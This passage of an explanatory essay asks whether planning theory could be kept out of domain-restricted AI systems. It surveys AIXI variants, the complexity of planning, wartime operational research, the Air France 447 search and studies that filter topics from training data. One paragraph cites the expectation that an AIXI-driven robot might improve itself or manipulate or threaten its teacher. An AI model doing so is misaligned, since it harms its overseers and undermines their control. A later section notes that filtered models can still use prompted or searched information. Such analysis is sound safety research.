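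They suggest treating the machines in their proofs as unnatural, but nobody has found a good definition of a natural one. They attribute AIXI's difficulty to poor exploration. A discounting agent has to start collecting rewards before it knows much, so it relies on its prior, and without more exploration the prior's biases remain. BayesExp, a variant of AIXI that explores deliberately, eventually gets an average reward close to the best still available to it in every computable environment. But it must sometimes take actions that it calculates are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. As with the discounted guarantees for E3, it can also meet this standard after falling into a trap where little reward is available.

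### An agent outside its world

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who presses buttons and watches the screen but isn't part of the game. AIXI's definition assumes that nothing in the environment can alter how it chooses actions. A real robot's computer is part of the physical world, so a person with the right tools can alter how the robot chooses actions.

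Other agents cause a related problem. AIXI's hypotheses include only environments that a program can at least approximate from below, and no program can approximate AIXI itself in this way. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that these hypotheses therefore exclude any environment containing a second AIXI.

An obvious repair is to predict the agent's actions and the environment's responses together, as one sequence. Wyeth and Hutter prove that this can fail even if the environment just copies each action back to the agent. For some sequences of actions, the predictor never reliably assigns the copy a probability close to 1. Rescaling the predictions so that the probabilities add up to 1 fixes this for deterministic environments. In the proof of failure, an adversary picks the actions, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would ever pick such a sequence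 itself.

They think more highly of reflective AIXI, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed. It lets every hypothesis consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. Agents and environments are then equally powerful, so one agent can include another in its hypotheses. Reflective AIXI still assumes unlimited computing power.

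Self-AIXI, from 2023, predicts its own behaviour as well as the environment's. According to *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), these predictions replace the search through all future sequences of actions. The agent looks for the best next action, assuming it will then behave as it predicts.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an agent called AIQI. It predicts the total reward that will follow each available action, takes the action with the highest prediction, and occasionally acts at random. It doesn't simulate the environment or plan. Earlier universal agents all used a model of the environment, and Kim and Lee cite the 2024 textbook on universal AI by Hutter, David Quarel and Elliot Catt among the works that listed a model-free one as an open problem. They prove that AIQI eventually gets within any chosen margin of the best reward still possible,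 provided that its hypotheses include the true relation between its actions and its later rewards. This condition is demanding because the relation depends on how AIQI itself behaves. Kim and Lee also prove a similar result for Self-AIXI under weaker assumptions than the original proof.

### Two readings of the formula

One could take AIXI as proof that goal pursuit has the same core in every domain. Its formula fits on one line and is not specific to any subject. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) names just two foundations for it, universal induction and the theory of optimal sequential decisions. Troubling behaviour also seems to follow from the formula alone, even though the formula contains nothing about people. Hutter expected that a robot running AIXI would probably improve itself, because this helps increase reward, and he listed manipulating or threatening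 its teacher as another possibility. These are convergent instrumental goals, but the robot would still have to learn about its teacher before it could manipulate them.

On the opposite reading, AIXI shows that a complete specification provides little capability. The formula has been public since 2000, and knowing it does not make anyone better at tic-tac-toe. Even the approximation took its prediction trees from data compression and its search method from computer Go. Developers could therefore remove every paper on AIXI from a system's training data, and the data would still cover both methods.

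The second reading fits the evidence better. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior plans perfectly, with unlimited computing power, but can still do worse than choosing actions by coin flip. Good planning is evidently not enough without a suitable prior, which the theory does not supply. AIQI can approach the best possible reward without planning, if its hypotheses are good enough. In these theories, an agent's success depends at least as much on induction as on planning. Developers of a domain-restricted scientific system might try to withhold the planning half of AIXI, but they could hardly withhold induction, because the system's purpose is to learn to predict from data.

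## How hard planning is in general

No computer can run AIXI, because the formula covers every possible program. Ordinary planning problems are far smaller, but many are still too hard to solve exactly. That could be reassuring, because if planning well in every environment takes more computation than anyone will ever have, a system could learn all of sequential decision theory and still be unable to pursue goals in general.

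### Measuring difficulty

Complexity theorists study how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the length n of its description. They consider polynomial growth manageable, such as time proportional to n³. Exponential growth soon becomes unmanageable, since 2ⁿ steps is about a thousand when n is 10 and about 10³⁰ when n is 100.

Theorists usually turn planning problems into yes-or-no questions by asking whether any policy has an expected total reward above some threshold. Finding the best policy is at least as hard as answering that question. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues explain the usual classes of such questions in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*.

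| Class | What a computer needs to answer the question |
|---|---|
| P | Polynomial time |
| NP | Polynomial time, if it could always guess correctly whenever it has a choice |
| PSPACE | A polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes |
| EXP | Exponential time |
| NEXP | Exponential time, if it could always guess correctly |

Each class contains the ones above it. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. Theorists have proved that some problems in EXP are outside P. Most believe that NP and PSPACE also contain problems outside P, but nobody has proved it. Undecidable problems are harder than all of these, because no program can answer every case correctly, even with unlimited time and memory.

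| Planning problem | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| MDP with a list of all its states | P-complete |
| The same, but the planner observes nothing, for a limited number of steps | NP-complete |
| POMDP with a list of all its states, for a limited number of steps | PSPACE-complete |
| Problem without chance, described by features | PSPACE-complete |
| MDP described by features | EXP-complete |
| Two or more cooperating agents with separate observations, for a limited number of steps | NEXP-complete |
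| POMDP with no limit on the number of steps | Undecidable |

### Listing states or describing them

Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that solving MDPs is P-complete. Dynamic programming already solved these problems in polynomial time. P-completeness means that splitting the work among many processors probably cannot speed it up very much, except when each action has only one possible result.

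"Polynomial" here means polynomial in the number of states, which can be enormous. Boutilier and colleagues describe an office robot problem with five possible robot locations, five levels of laboratory tidiness and four yes-or-no features, such as whether the robot is carrying coffee. That makes 400 states, and each further yes-or-no feature doubles the number. Fifty yes-or-no features make about 10¹⁵ states. If any state can lead to any other, one round of value iteration then takes about 10³⁰ steps per action, or about 40,000 years on a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second.

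Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, summarise what happens when people describe an MDP by its features instead of listing its states. Deciding whether some plan reaches a goal with a high enough probability becomes EXP-complete, so no program can always do it in polynomial time. If the plan can take only a polynomial number of actions, the problem is PSPACE-complete. They add that knowing a plan exists may be of little use, because the plan could be too long to write down.

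Planning can be hard even when nothing is uncertain. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, studied planning problems in which each action has preconditions and effects. For example, drilling a hole might require that the part is clamped and the drill has power, and its effect would be that the part has a hole. Bylander proved that deciding whether any sequence of actions reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects.

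Planning is hard partly because plans can be very long. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, takes about 2⁵⁰ (roughly 10¹⁵) moves with 50 discs. A program can still search for a plan that long with little memory by trying every possible halfway state and checking each half of the route in the same way. Fifty halvings reduce 2⁵⁰ steps to one, so the program has to store only about 50 states at a time, but the search takes far too long to finish.

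Planning becomes manageable under severe restrictions, for example if each action changes only one thing and its preconditions never require something to be false. The complexity of some other restricted cases is still not fully known. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) studies one of them, in which each action has one precondition and one effect. Theorists know that this problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as anything in NP, but not whether it belongs to NP.

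### Counting policies for hidden states

In a POMDP, the right action can depend on everything the planner has observed. Suppose the gardener can water or wait each day, and the soil's surface then feels either dry or moist. A plan for five days needs one action for the first day, two for the second (one for each way the surface might feel), then four, eight and sixteen. The plan is a tree with 31 nodes and two possible actions at each, so there are 2³¹, or about 2 billion, possible plans. With six days there are about 9 × 10¹⁸. If touching the surface revealed the true state, the gardener would need only one decision for the first day and two for each later day, so there would be 512 five-day plans.

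Replacing the history with a belief state makes the tree unnecessary, but the number of possible beliefs is also very large. If probabilities are rounded to the nearest tenth, there are 92,378 beliefs with 10 states and about 63 billion with 50. Rounding to tenths would also be much too coarse for 50 states.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that for some planning problems, a planner probably cannot carry out the best policy efficiently, even after unlimited preparation. If so, a laboratory could not produce a small controller that always acts optimally on those problems, even by computing for years.

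### Questions that no program can settle

Planning is even harder when the number of steps is unlimited. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* that no program can then always determine whether some plan's probability of success exceeds a given threshold.

The proof depends on an older result about machines that read symbols and change state at random. Choosing the symbols is like choosing actions without seeing their results. Rote's *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness Is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* shows that the question is undecidable even for one particular machine with seven states and a few symbols, when only the initial probabilities vary.

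Rote encodes a word puzzle in those probabilities. The solver is given pairs of words and must find a sequence of pairs, with repeats allowed, in which the first words joined in order match the second words joined in order. With the pairs (a, ab) and (bb, b), taking one of each gives "abb" both times. Computer scientists have long known that no program can solve every such puzzle. In Rote's machine, the probability of success exceeds 1/7 only for sequences that solve the puzzle.

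A program can still find a good enough plan, if one exists, by trying all short plans, then longer ones, and calculating each one's probability of success. But if none exists, the program may search forever without establishing that.

Madani and colleagues' result also covers discounted rewards, but there it matters much less in practice. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, everything after the first 66 steps is worth less than 0.01 in total, so a planner can ignore it. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001) explain in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that exact algorithms can stop once their policy is within a chosen margin of the best. Reaching that margin may still take exponential time.

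A limit on memory also makes some of these questions decidable. In *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete*, Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) ask whether a planner can make its probability of reaching a goal as close to 1 as it likes. Suppose a reaction has a 1/2 chance of finishing in each minute, nobody can observe whether it has finished, and opening the vessel too early ruins it. Waiting ten minutes gives a 99.9% chance of success, and waiting longer raises the chance, but never to 100%. The question is undecidable in general, but they prove that it is NP-complete if the planner's memory has a fixed size, as any real controller's does.

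### Planning together without talking

Planning for several agents can be harder than planning for one, even if they share a goal. Bernstein and colleagues consider agents that make separate observations and choose actions that jointly determine what happens, such as robots playing football or controllers in different parts of a power grid. The problem is NEXP-complete even with two agents and fewer steps than states, so no program can solve every case in polynomial time, whether or not P equals NP or PSPACE.

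The proof uses a tiling puzzle. Two agents are each told one location on a huge grid, and each has to name a tile for it without knowing the other's location. They are penalised if their locations are adjacent and the tiles don't fit together, or if their locations are the same and the tiles differ. To be sure of avoiding a penalty, they have to agree on a tiling of the whole grid in advance. Twenty binary digits are enough to give the width of a grid a million squares across, so a short problem description can require a plan that covers a trillion squares.

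The difficulty comes from each agent having to act only on its own observations. If the agents could freely share everything they saw, a single planner could choose for all of them, and the problem would be an ordinary POMDP.

### Settling for a good plan

In general, planning is still hard when a slightly worse plan is acceptable. Lusena and colleagues proved that, unless P equals PSPACE, no polynomial-time algorithm for POMDPs with a limited number of steps can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the best possible reward. For MDPs described by features, getting within a fixed amount of the best reward is EXP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can always do this.

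They take this as advice to stop looking for an algorithm that is always fast and always finds a solution close to the best. They add that existing algorithms will do both on many individual problems, but nobody can guarantee this for all of them.

### No free lunch

Some people cite the no-free-lunch theorems against general intelligence. David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version in 1997. It covers search methods that look for an input with a good result by trying inputs one at a time, without repeats. All such methods, including picking inputs at random, do equally well on average when every possible assignment of results to inputs counts equally.

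For example, three catalysts may each work or fail, which gives eight possible worlds. A chemist has two trials to find one that works. Whichever two the chemist tries, at least one works in six of the eight worlds. Learning from the first trial doesn't improve the choice of the second, because in the four worlds where the first catalyst fails, the second and third each work in two. When all eight worlds are weighted equally, the results for catalysts already tried don't help predict the results for the others.

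Yields in real chemistry follow patterns. Suppose a reaction can run at 20 temperatures and the yield at each is scored from 0 to 9. A chemist expects, roughly, that yields at neighbouring temperatures will always be within one point of each other. There are 10²⁰ possible tables of yields, and fewer than one in 8 billion of them meet that condition. The theorem gives every table the same weight, so its average almost entirely reflects tables where yields jump around without any pattern.

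A method that assumes smooth yields can do much better than random choice in the smooth worlds and very slightly worse on average in the rest. The theorems therefore don't prevent a system from pursuing many different goals in one fairly regular world, but they do show that any advantage over random choice has to come from assumptions that fit that world. AIXI makes one such assumption by giving shorter programs more prior weight, and the results on dogmatic priors show how badly an agent can do with a poorly chosen prior.

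### Whether hardness limits general goal pursuit

Bylander begins his paper by arguing that intractable theories cannot explain intelligence, because no intelligent creature has time for intractable computations. He concludes that his results are "not encouraging for domain-independent planning". But they don't rule out a machine that is a capable general planner. People plan for many purposes even though the same theorems apply to them, so they must be solving easier cases or accepting imperfect plans. A machine could do both, and Bylander accepts that heuristic methods are reasonable when partial or approximate solutions will do.

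Rearranging stacks of blocks is a standard test problem that researchers now also give to language models. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, but finding a plan that works is easy. Anyone can put all the blocks on the table and then build the new stacks from the bottom up, which takes at most two moves per block.

According to *Adaptive Information Belief Space Planning* (2022), Monte Carlo tree search can in the worst case need a number of simulations given by a stack of exponentials, e to the power of e to the power of e and so on. A stack of three e's is about 3.8 million, and a stack of four is a number with over 1.6 million digits. AlphaZero still reached champion level in chess with a version of this search, because chess positions are far from the worst case.

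Some planning methods avoid the problem of too many states. Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng developed sparse sampling, which needs only a simulator. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) describes the steps. For each action available now, the program samples a fixed number of possible next states. It does the same from each of those states, down to a chosen depth. Then it works backwards, averaging over the sampled states and taking the best action at each point, as in the Bellman equation.

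With two actions and ten samples per action, this takes about 3.4 million calls to the simulator at a depth of five steps and about 11 trillion at ten. *Monte Carlo \*-Minimax Search* (2013) explains that the number of samples needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on the number of states, so 5,000 features require no more samples than 50. But the number of samples grows exponentially with depth, and *Graph Sparse Sampling* (2026) notes that this is unavoidable in the worst case if the planner can only run the simulator and can't inspect how it works. The lock that reacts only after 20 presses is such a case, since simulating it gives no useful information until the last press. *Graph Sparse Sampling* proposes sharing sampled states between branches instead of growing a separate tree from each one, so that a planner can use far more samples.

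Planning with hidden states is easier when observations are informative. In *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022), Noah Golowich and colleagues showed that it can be done in quasi-polynomial time if different beliefs lead to noticeably different observations. Quasi-polynomial time grows roughly like n to the power log n. For n = 1,000, that is about 10³⁰, compared with 10³⁰¹ for 2ⁿ.

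*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) needs only a weaker condition. Whatever the true state is, a guess based on the latest observation alone must be right with at least some fixed probability. The gardener meets this condition by guessing that the roots are as dry or as moist as the surface feels, which is right at least 70% of the time in either state. Over five days, the chance that every guess is wrong is at most 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. The gardener doesn't know which guesses were right, but Dobson and colleagues show that a planner can track the probability that each guess was the last correct one. From these probabilities and the recent history, it can approximate its belief without storing earlier events.

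Their result places no restrictions on how the state changes, and a program can check the condition efficiently. A designer can therefore make planning easier by adding better sensors, even if the system itself cannot change. The guarantee is still far from practical, because their bound is around 10⁴⁰ computational steps for a problem with 2 actions, 10 states, 10 observations, 10 steps, a permitted error of 0.1 and a 50% chance of guessing correctly, if its unspecified constants equal 1. Golowich and colleagues had also shown that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm can do fundamentally better on every problem of this kind.

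A planner that competes with others only needs a better plan than theirs. AlphaZero beat Stockfish although neither program plays perfect chess. The difficulty of planning can still narrow the gap between rivals. In the sparse-sampling example, each further step of lookahead multiplies the work by 20, so a planner with a thousand times as much computing power can look only about two steps further ahead. Being better at choosing which options to examine can help more than extra computing power, as it did for AlphaZero. AlphaZero learned to do this from experience of chess, and the general theory of planning could not have supplied that ability.

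People can also make problems hard on purpose. A file encrypted with a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible keys, and a computer that tried a trillion a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. No known planning method gets around this, but a planner could instead look for someone who has the key.

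## Wartime operational research and search theory

The Second World War provides a rough test of how much general methods help in practice, which worst-case theorems don't show. During the war, Britain and the United States asked physicists, mathematicians and other civilian scientists to improve military operations that most of them knew little about. The British called this work operational research, and the Americans called it operations research.

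### Scientists against submarines

The physicist Patrick Blackett led much of the British work. He started with the air war and then moved to the Admiralty, according to Naval Gazing's *OR in the Atlantic*.

One of the best-known results came from analysts at RAF Coastal Command, whose aircraft hunted German submarines (U-boats). The aircraft's depth charges exploded 100 feet down, which suited a U-boat that had had time to dive, but by then the aircrew could only guess where it was. A U-boat near the surface was an easier target, but an explosion at 100 feet would do it little harm. The analysts recommended a setting of 25 feet. According to the blog post *operations research* (2019), attacks on submerged U-boats sank 1% of them and damaged 14% before the change, and sank 7% and damaged 11% after it. Weapons and tactics were also changing, so the new setting may not explain the whole difference.

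The best convoy size was less obvious. Large convoys were slower and put more strain on ports, but each could have more escorts. Naval Gazing reports that a first analysis favoured small convoys, although Blackett's group eventually recommended large ones. Part of the reason is that a convoy's perimeter grows more slowly than the number of ships in it. If 120 merchant ships and 18 escorts sail as two equal convoys instead of three, each convoy has 50% more escorts but a perimeter only about 22% longer, so the escorts can guard it more closely. The U-boats also have fewer convoys to find.

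In the United States, the MIT physicist Philip Morse set up the Anti-Submarine Warfare Operations Research Group in spring 1942, with George Kimball as his deputy. Morse thought outsiders could help because a crew might see only one U-boat in the whole war. HistoryNet quotes him as saying, "There was no such thing as an experienced antisubmarine air crew." The only way to learn which tactics worked was to compare reports from many crews. The scientists' success is less surprising given that they were not competing with people who had years of practice.

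Search theory could recommend altitudes and flight patterns only if the scientists knew how far away a crew could spot a U-boat, and the first reports were too haphazard to use. "We believed our theory, we didn't believe the reports, and we wanted more data," Morse recalled, according to CNA, the research organisation that grew out of his group. He insisted on sending analysts to military bases, and by the end of the war 43 had worked in 15 commands.

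The Operations Research Group's *ORG Summary Report* (1945) describes the help the analysts had. At the headquarters in New York and Miami, they could read detailed operational records and took part in planning. The Washington office received about 1,600 reports a month and put nearly all the important data on naval operations onto punched cards.

The report credits the group with several successes. At Gibraltar, an analyst helped plan a barrier of destroyers and aircraft that trapped three submarines and kept many others out of the Mediterranean. The group also used prisoners' statements and other intelligence to work out how a new German torpedo homed in on a ship's sound. A laboratory built a replica of the torpedo's controls, and a countermeasure was in production by the time the Germans were making the torpedo in quantity. The torpedo then hit only one or two destroyers a month. This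 success depended on knowledge of physics as well as general methods of analysis. The group was moving to a peacetime contract when it wrote the report, so it had reason to emphasise its achievements.

In *Antisubmarine Warfare in World War II*, Sternhell and Thorndike (1946) were more cautious, writing that the principles they had derived strictly applied only to that war, although the methods of evaluation were of more general interest. New weapons and countermeasures soon made most conclusions out of date. Outcomes also depended on much besides tactics. For example, *Effect on U-Boat Performance of Intelligence Obtained from Decryption of Allied Communications* estimates that German code-breaking doubled the rate at which U-boats found convoys.

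The scientists made up for their lack of military knowledge with records, visits to bases and conversations with officers. A domain-restricted system trained on nothing about the subject might do the same if people gave it similar data and access. But the scientists also started with an ordinary adult's understanding of people and war, which such a system might lack.

### How long to search

Bernard Koopman, a mathematician in Morse's group, worked out how likely a search is to succeed. Richardson, in *Search Theory*, writes that many of the basic concepts were in place by spring 1942. Koopman's formula for a random search is

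detection probability = 1 − e^(−W × v × t / A)

where v is the searcher's speed, t is the time spent searching and A is the area. W is the sweep width, which measures how well the searcher can detect the object. For example, if a searcher finds half of the objects within 2 km on either side and none beyond that, the sweep width is 2 km. A perfect searcher would find the same number in a strip 2 km wide.

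Suppose a ship with a sweep width of 2 km searches 400 square kilometres of water for an object, travelling at 20 km/h for 10 hours. It sweeps 2 × 20 × 10 = 400 square kilometres, so it would be certain to find the object if it never covered the same water twice. But a random track crosses some places several times and misses others.

The exponential comes from treating the track as many small pieces placed independently at random. With 100 pieces, each covering 1% of the area, the probability that all of them miss is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%. As the pieces get smaller and more numerous, this approaches e⁻¹, or 36.8%, so the ship has a 63% chance of finding the object. Searching for twice as long raises this to 86%, so the second ten hours add much less than the first. Evenly spaced tracks can do somewhat better than random ones, but crews find them hard to follow exactly.

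The formula applies to a U-boat, a lifeboat or a lost hiker, but the sweep width must be measured. In 1944, Morse's group had to measure it again when U-boats began using the schnorchel, a breathing tube that let them stay underwater. The tube was so small that it appeared on only some of the radar's scans. Decades later, *Sweep Width Estimation for Ground Search and Rescue* presented its procedure as the first practical and scientifically sound way to determine detection probabilities on land. Robe, one of its authors, had run more than a dozen detection experiments for the U.S. Coast Guard.

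### Where to search

Searchers usually have some idea where to look. Suppose there are two areas like the one in the example, and the object has an 80% chance of being in the first and a 20% chance of being in the second. The ship has 20 hours in total and can move between the areas instantly.

The best plan is always to search where the next minute has the highest chance of success, so the ship should start in the first area. If the object is there, 13.9 hours of searching has a 75% chance of finding it. The probability that the object is there and the ship misses it is therefore 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.2, the same as the probability that it is in the second area. If the ship still hasn't found the object, the two areas are now equally likely by Bayes' rule, and the ship should divide the remaining time equally between them.

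| Plan | Hours in first area | Hours in second area | Chance of success | Chance if the areas are really equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 10 | 10 | 63% | 63% |
| First area only | 20 | 0 | 69% | 43% |
| Best plan | 16.9 | 3.1 | 71% | 54% |

Choosing the best next step works here because searching one area does not limit what the ship can do later. It did not work for the alloy because the scientist could only cool it and so could not undo a step. If travel between the areas took time, the crew would have to plan further ahead, and if the U-boat tried to escape, the search would become a pursuit game.

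In the last column of the table, the initial probabilities are wrong, and the "best" plan does worse than an equal split. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) studies the difference between the searcher's estimate and the true chance of success. It shows that the true chance still approaches 100% as the search time grows without limit, but few searches can go on that long.

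### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic with 228 people on board. Investigators knew the wreck was within 40 nautical miles of the aircraft's last reported position, an area of about 17,000 square kilometres. Searchers on two ships listened for the flight recorders' underwater beacons for 31 days but heard nothing. A sonar search that August also failed.

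Oceanographers then used the positions of floating bodies and debris to estimate where the aircraft had gone down. They removed paths that looked like outliers and drew a rectangle that was supposed to have a 95% chance of containing the wreck. Searches of the rectangle in 2010 and of areas to its south and west found nothing.

The French accident investigators then asked Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), who describe the work in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, to draw a new probability map. The team combined three possible accounts of the crash:

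| Basis for the map | Weight |
|---|---|
| Every place within 40 nautical miles is equally likely | 35% |
| The aircraft came down about as far away as those in nine earlier accidents involving loss of control | 35% |
| The bodies drifted from the crash site with the wind and currents | 30% |

Stone and colleagues used the oceanographers' estimates of the currents, but the uncertainty spread the possible crash sites far beyond the 40-mile circle, so they gave the drift account the lowest weight. They based the weights on their own judgement and discussions with the investigators.

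The team represented the map by 75,000 possible locations and reduced the weight of each location that a search had covered. A location covered by sonar kept 10% of its weight, because Stone and colleagues estimated that sonar would find a wreck there 90% of the time. One within range of the ships listening for the beacons kept 23%, to allow for missed signals and broken beacons. The team then rescaled the weights to add up to 100%. Because the team doubted that the beacons had worked, it drew a second map on the assumption that both had failed.

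The next search began near the centre of the circle and found the wreck within a week, in April 2011. The ships listening for the beacons had already passed over this area. Investigators later connected the recovered beacon to a charged battery, and it produced no signal. The wreck was in a high-probability area on the second map. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (Welsh, 2014) pointed out that the team would have missed it if they had ruled out every area already searched.

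Stone and colleagues think that planning the 2010 search without Bayesian methods delayed the discovery by up to a year. One search can't establish this, especially since earlier unsuccessful searches had ruled out many other places by 2011. Welsh was also unsure whether a Bayesian analysis of the information behind the rectangle would have given a different result. The team's wide range of possible crash sites suggests that such an analysis would at least have given a less certain result. The U.S. Coast Guard uses a Bayesian program to plan searches every day, according to *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014).

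### From RAND to industry

After the war, military research on planning continued at the RAND Corporation, which worked for the U.S. Air Force. Bellman, then a mathematician at Stanford, spent the summer of 1949 at RAND, where his colleague Ed Paxson suggested that he study decisions with several stages. This work became dynamic programming.

*Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming* (Dreyfus, 2002) collects Bellman's recollections. Bellman wrote that he chose the name "dynamic programming" in 1950 to hide his mathematics from the defence secretary, Charles Wilson, who hated research. This can't be entirely accurate, because Wilson did not take office until 1953. The equation for Bellman's gold-mining problem came from "multi-strike analysis", the planning of repeated military attacks.

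Bellman developed his method for decisions with uncertain results, and it took him several years to apply it to control problems without uncertainty. He later wrote that he should have seen the connection earlier.

Operational research also spread to civilian work. *The futures of OR* (Pidd, 2001) mentions a large group at Britain's National Coal Board and reports that graduates of Pidd's university had recently gone into air traffic control, banking, health care, railways and retailing. Many of them did operational research under other job titles, for example in logistics departments. Pidd adds that the wartime scientists' approach succeeded when they had "sympathetic military leadership".

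In *The Future of Operational Research is Past* (1979), Russell Ackoff, a pioneer of civilian operations research, criticised the field's pursuit of optimisation and objectivity and blamed academic work for damaging its practice. Pidd quotes his complaint that practitioners "increasingly sought, selected and distorted" problems to fit their favourite techniques. Ackoff also objected to predicting the future and then preparing for it, because organisations can often change the future. He wanted analysts to help people design what they wanted. He used the word "messes" for the difficult situations that organisations face, in which the problem is unclear and the people involved want different things.

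Ackoff exaggerated when he declared American operations research dead. Pidd thought he was right that poorly defined strategic problems needed a different approach, but wrong to expect little from advanced mathematics, which companies later used to set prices. The field's own forecasts were sometimes wrong too. In 1986, a commission of Britain's Operational Research Society reported that the balance between in-house groups and outside consultants would stay stable, but within a few years privatisation had broken up large in-house groups in the coal, steel and energy industries.

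The wartime analysts could count sunken ships and U-boats, and their commanders broadly agreed on what they wanted. A company's analysts may have neither advantage. Pidd asks who is better off if a plan raises profits but many people lose their jobs. Bellman had similar doubts about using mathematics to solve society's problems. He wrote that nobody knew how to describe complicated systems of people, predict the consequences of decisions, or even state their objectives precisely.

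## Removing the theory from training data

Operational research spread the mathematics of planning to many civilian fields, so developers who wanted to train a domain-restricted system without it would have to search much more than textbooks. Nobody appears to have published an attempt, but researchers have removed medicine and parts of biology from training data, and others have tested whether models can infer information missing from their training data.

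### What a filter would have to find

| Kind of text | Examples | What a science system would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Named theory | Textbooks on dynamic programming, papers on Markov decision processes, lectures on optimal control | Standard methods for designing controllers |
| Uses of the theory | Control sections of engineering papers, software libraries, economic models, DNA comparison, analytical mechanics | Large parts of engineering, computing, biology and physics |
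| Ordinary accounts of planning | Laboratory protocols, project schedules, recipes, chess columns, histories of expeditions | Most descriptions of how people get things done |

Text that names the theory is the easiest to find, because phrases such as "Bellman equation" rarely mean anything else. Uses of the theory often lack these phrases. Biologists use dynamic programming to compare DNA sequences, building the best alignment of two long sequences from the best alignments of shorter pieces. An economist's model of how much a household should save each year may contain a Bellman equation with wealth as the state. Scientific software libraries include shortest-path routines and solvers for linear control problems. Physics texts contain the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, which is the equation used in control theory with different meanings for the symbols.

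Ordinary accounts of planning contain many examples of it but no theory. A recipe's advice to start the rice before the vegetables is a small piece of planning, and so is a laboratory protocol's instruction to warm up the incubator an hour before preparing the samples. Developers can hardly remove protocols from the training data of a system meant for laboratory work.

A list of forbidden words would not separate these kinds of text. The planning theory terms "state", "policy", "value" and "control" are also common in newspapers, and "action" is also a quantity in mechanics.

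### Removing medicine

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medicine from the training text of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, while trying to keep neighbouring subjects such as biology. They compared dropping every document that a classifier judged to be medical with filtering individual tokens (words or parts of words), which can remove a medical phrase and keep the rest of the document. In the stricter version of token filtering, a placeholder replaces each medical token, and the model is not trained to predict it.

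For the largest models, token removal slowed the learning of medicine more than 7,000-fold, meaning that an unfiltered model could learn to predict medical text equally well with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. Dropping whole documents slowed it only about 30-fold. Both methods became more effective as the models got larger.

The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. Rathi and Radford found that multiple-choice scores in the subjects they wanted to keep did not fall noticeably, except that token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, the subject closest to medicine. The models could still distinguish medical text from other text, and after token removal they learned to refuse medical questions more reliably than the unfiltered model.

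Filtering was also harder to undo than unlearning, in which developers train a finished model to forget something. Restoring the largest models to normal performance on medical text took 13 times as much further training after token removal as after a leading unlearning method.

Some of the study's other results are less encouraging for filtering out planning theory. The best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. When Rathi and Radford flipped more labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They could compensate by cutting everything that looked even slightly medical, but this also made the models worse at other subjects. People would probably disagree more about what counts as planning theory than about what counts as medicine, so the labels would contain more errors.

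Rathi and Radford also point out that their classifier identifies knowledge of a subject, whereas developers want to remove an ability. Some text may contribute to an ability without being recognisably about the subject. They note that OpenAI's GPT-2 learned basic French from English documents that contained occasional snippets of French. A model might learn planning the same way, from short passages in engineering documents. They add that much larger models might learn a removed subject from the few examples the classifier misses.

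### Removing dangerous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters to keep them from learning about biological weapons. They used less harmful knowledge of related biology as a stand-in for knowledge of those weapons. Their filter flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list. The strict version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in the final stage. A milder version used a classifier to keep some flagged documents in the final stage. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

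The filtered models did no better than chance on the removed topics when they had to judge each possible answer separately. When they could compare the answers, they did worse than the unfiltered model but better than chance, perhaps partly by using clues in the wording. O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of unrelated abilities.

They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on text about the removed topics. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens. This was more than ten times as much as models withstood when developers had added safeguards only after training. Further training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid one of the safeguards added after training.

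However, filtering did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Both filtered and unfiltered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics, prevented the models from using the abstract in this way. But none of the defences worked when a model was both trained further and given the abstract. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also warns that a model trained without a dangerous capability may still acquire it through online search.

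### Why planning theory is different

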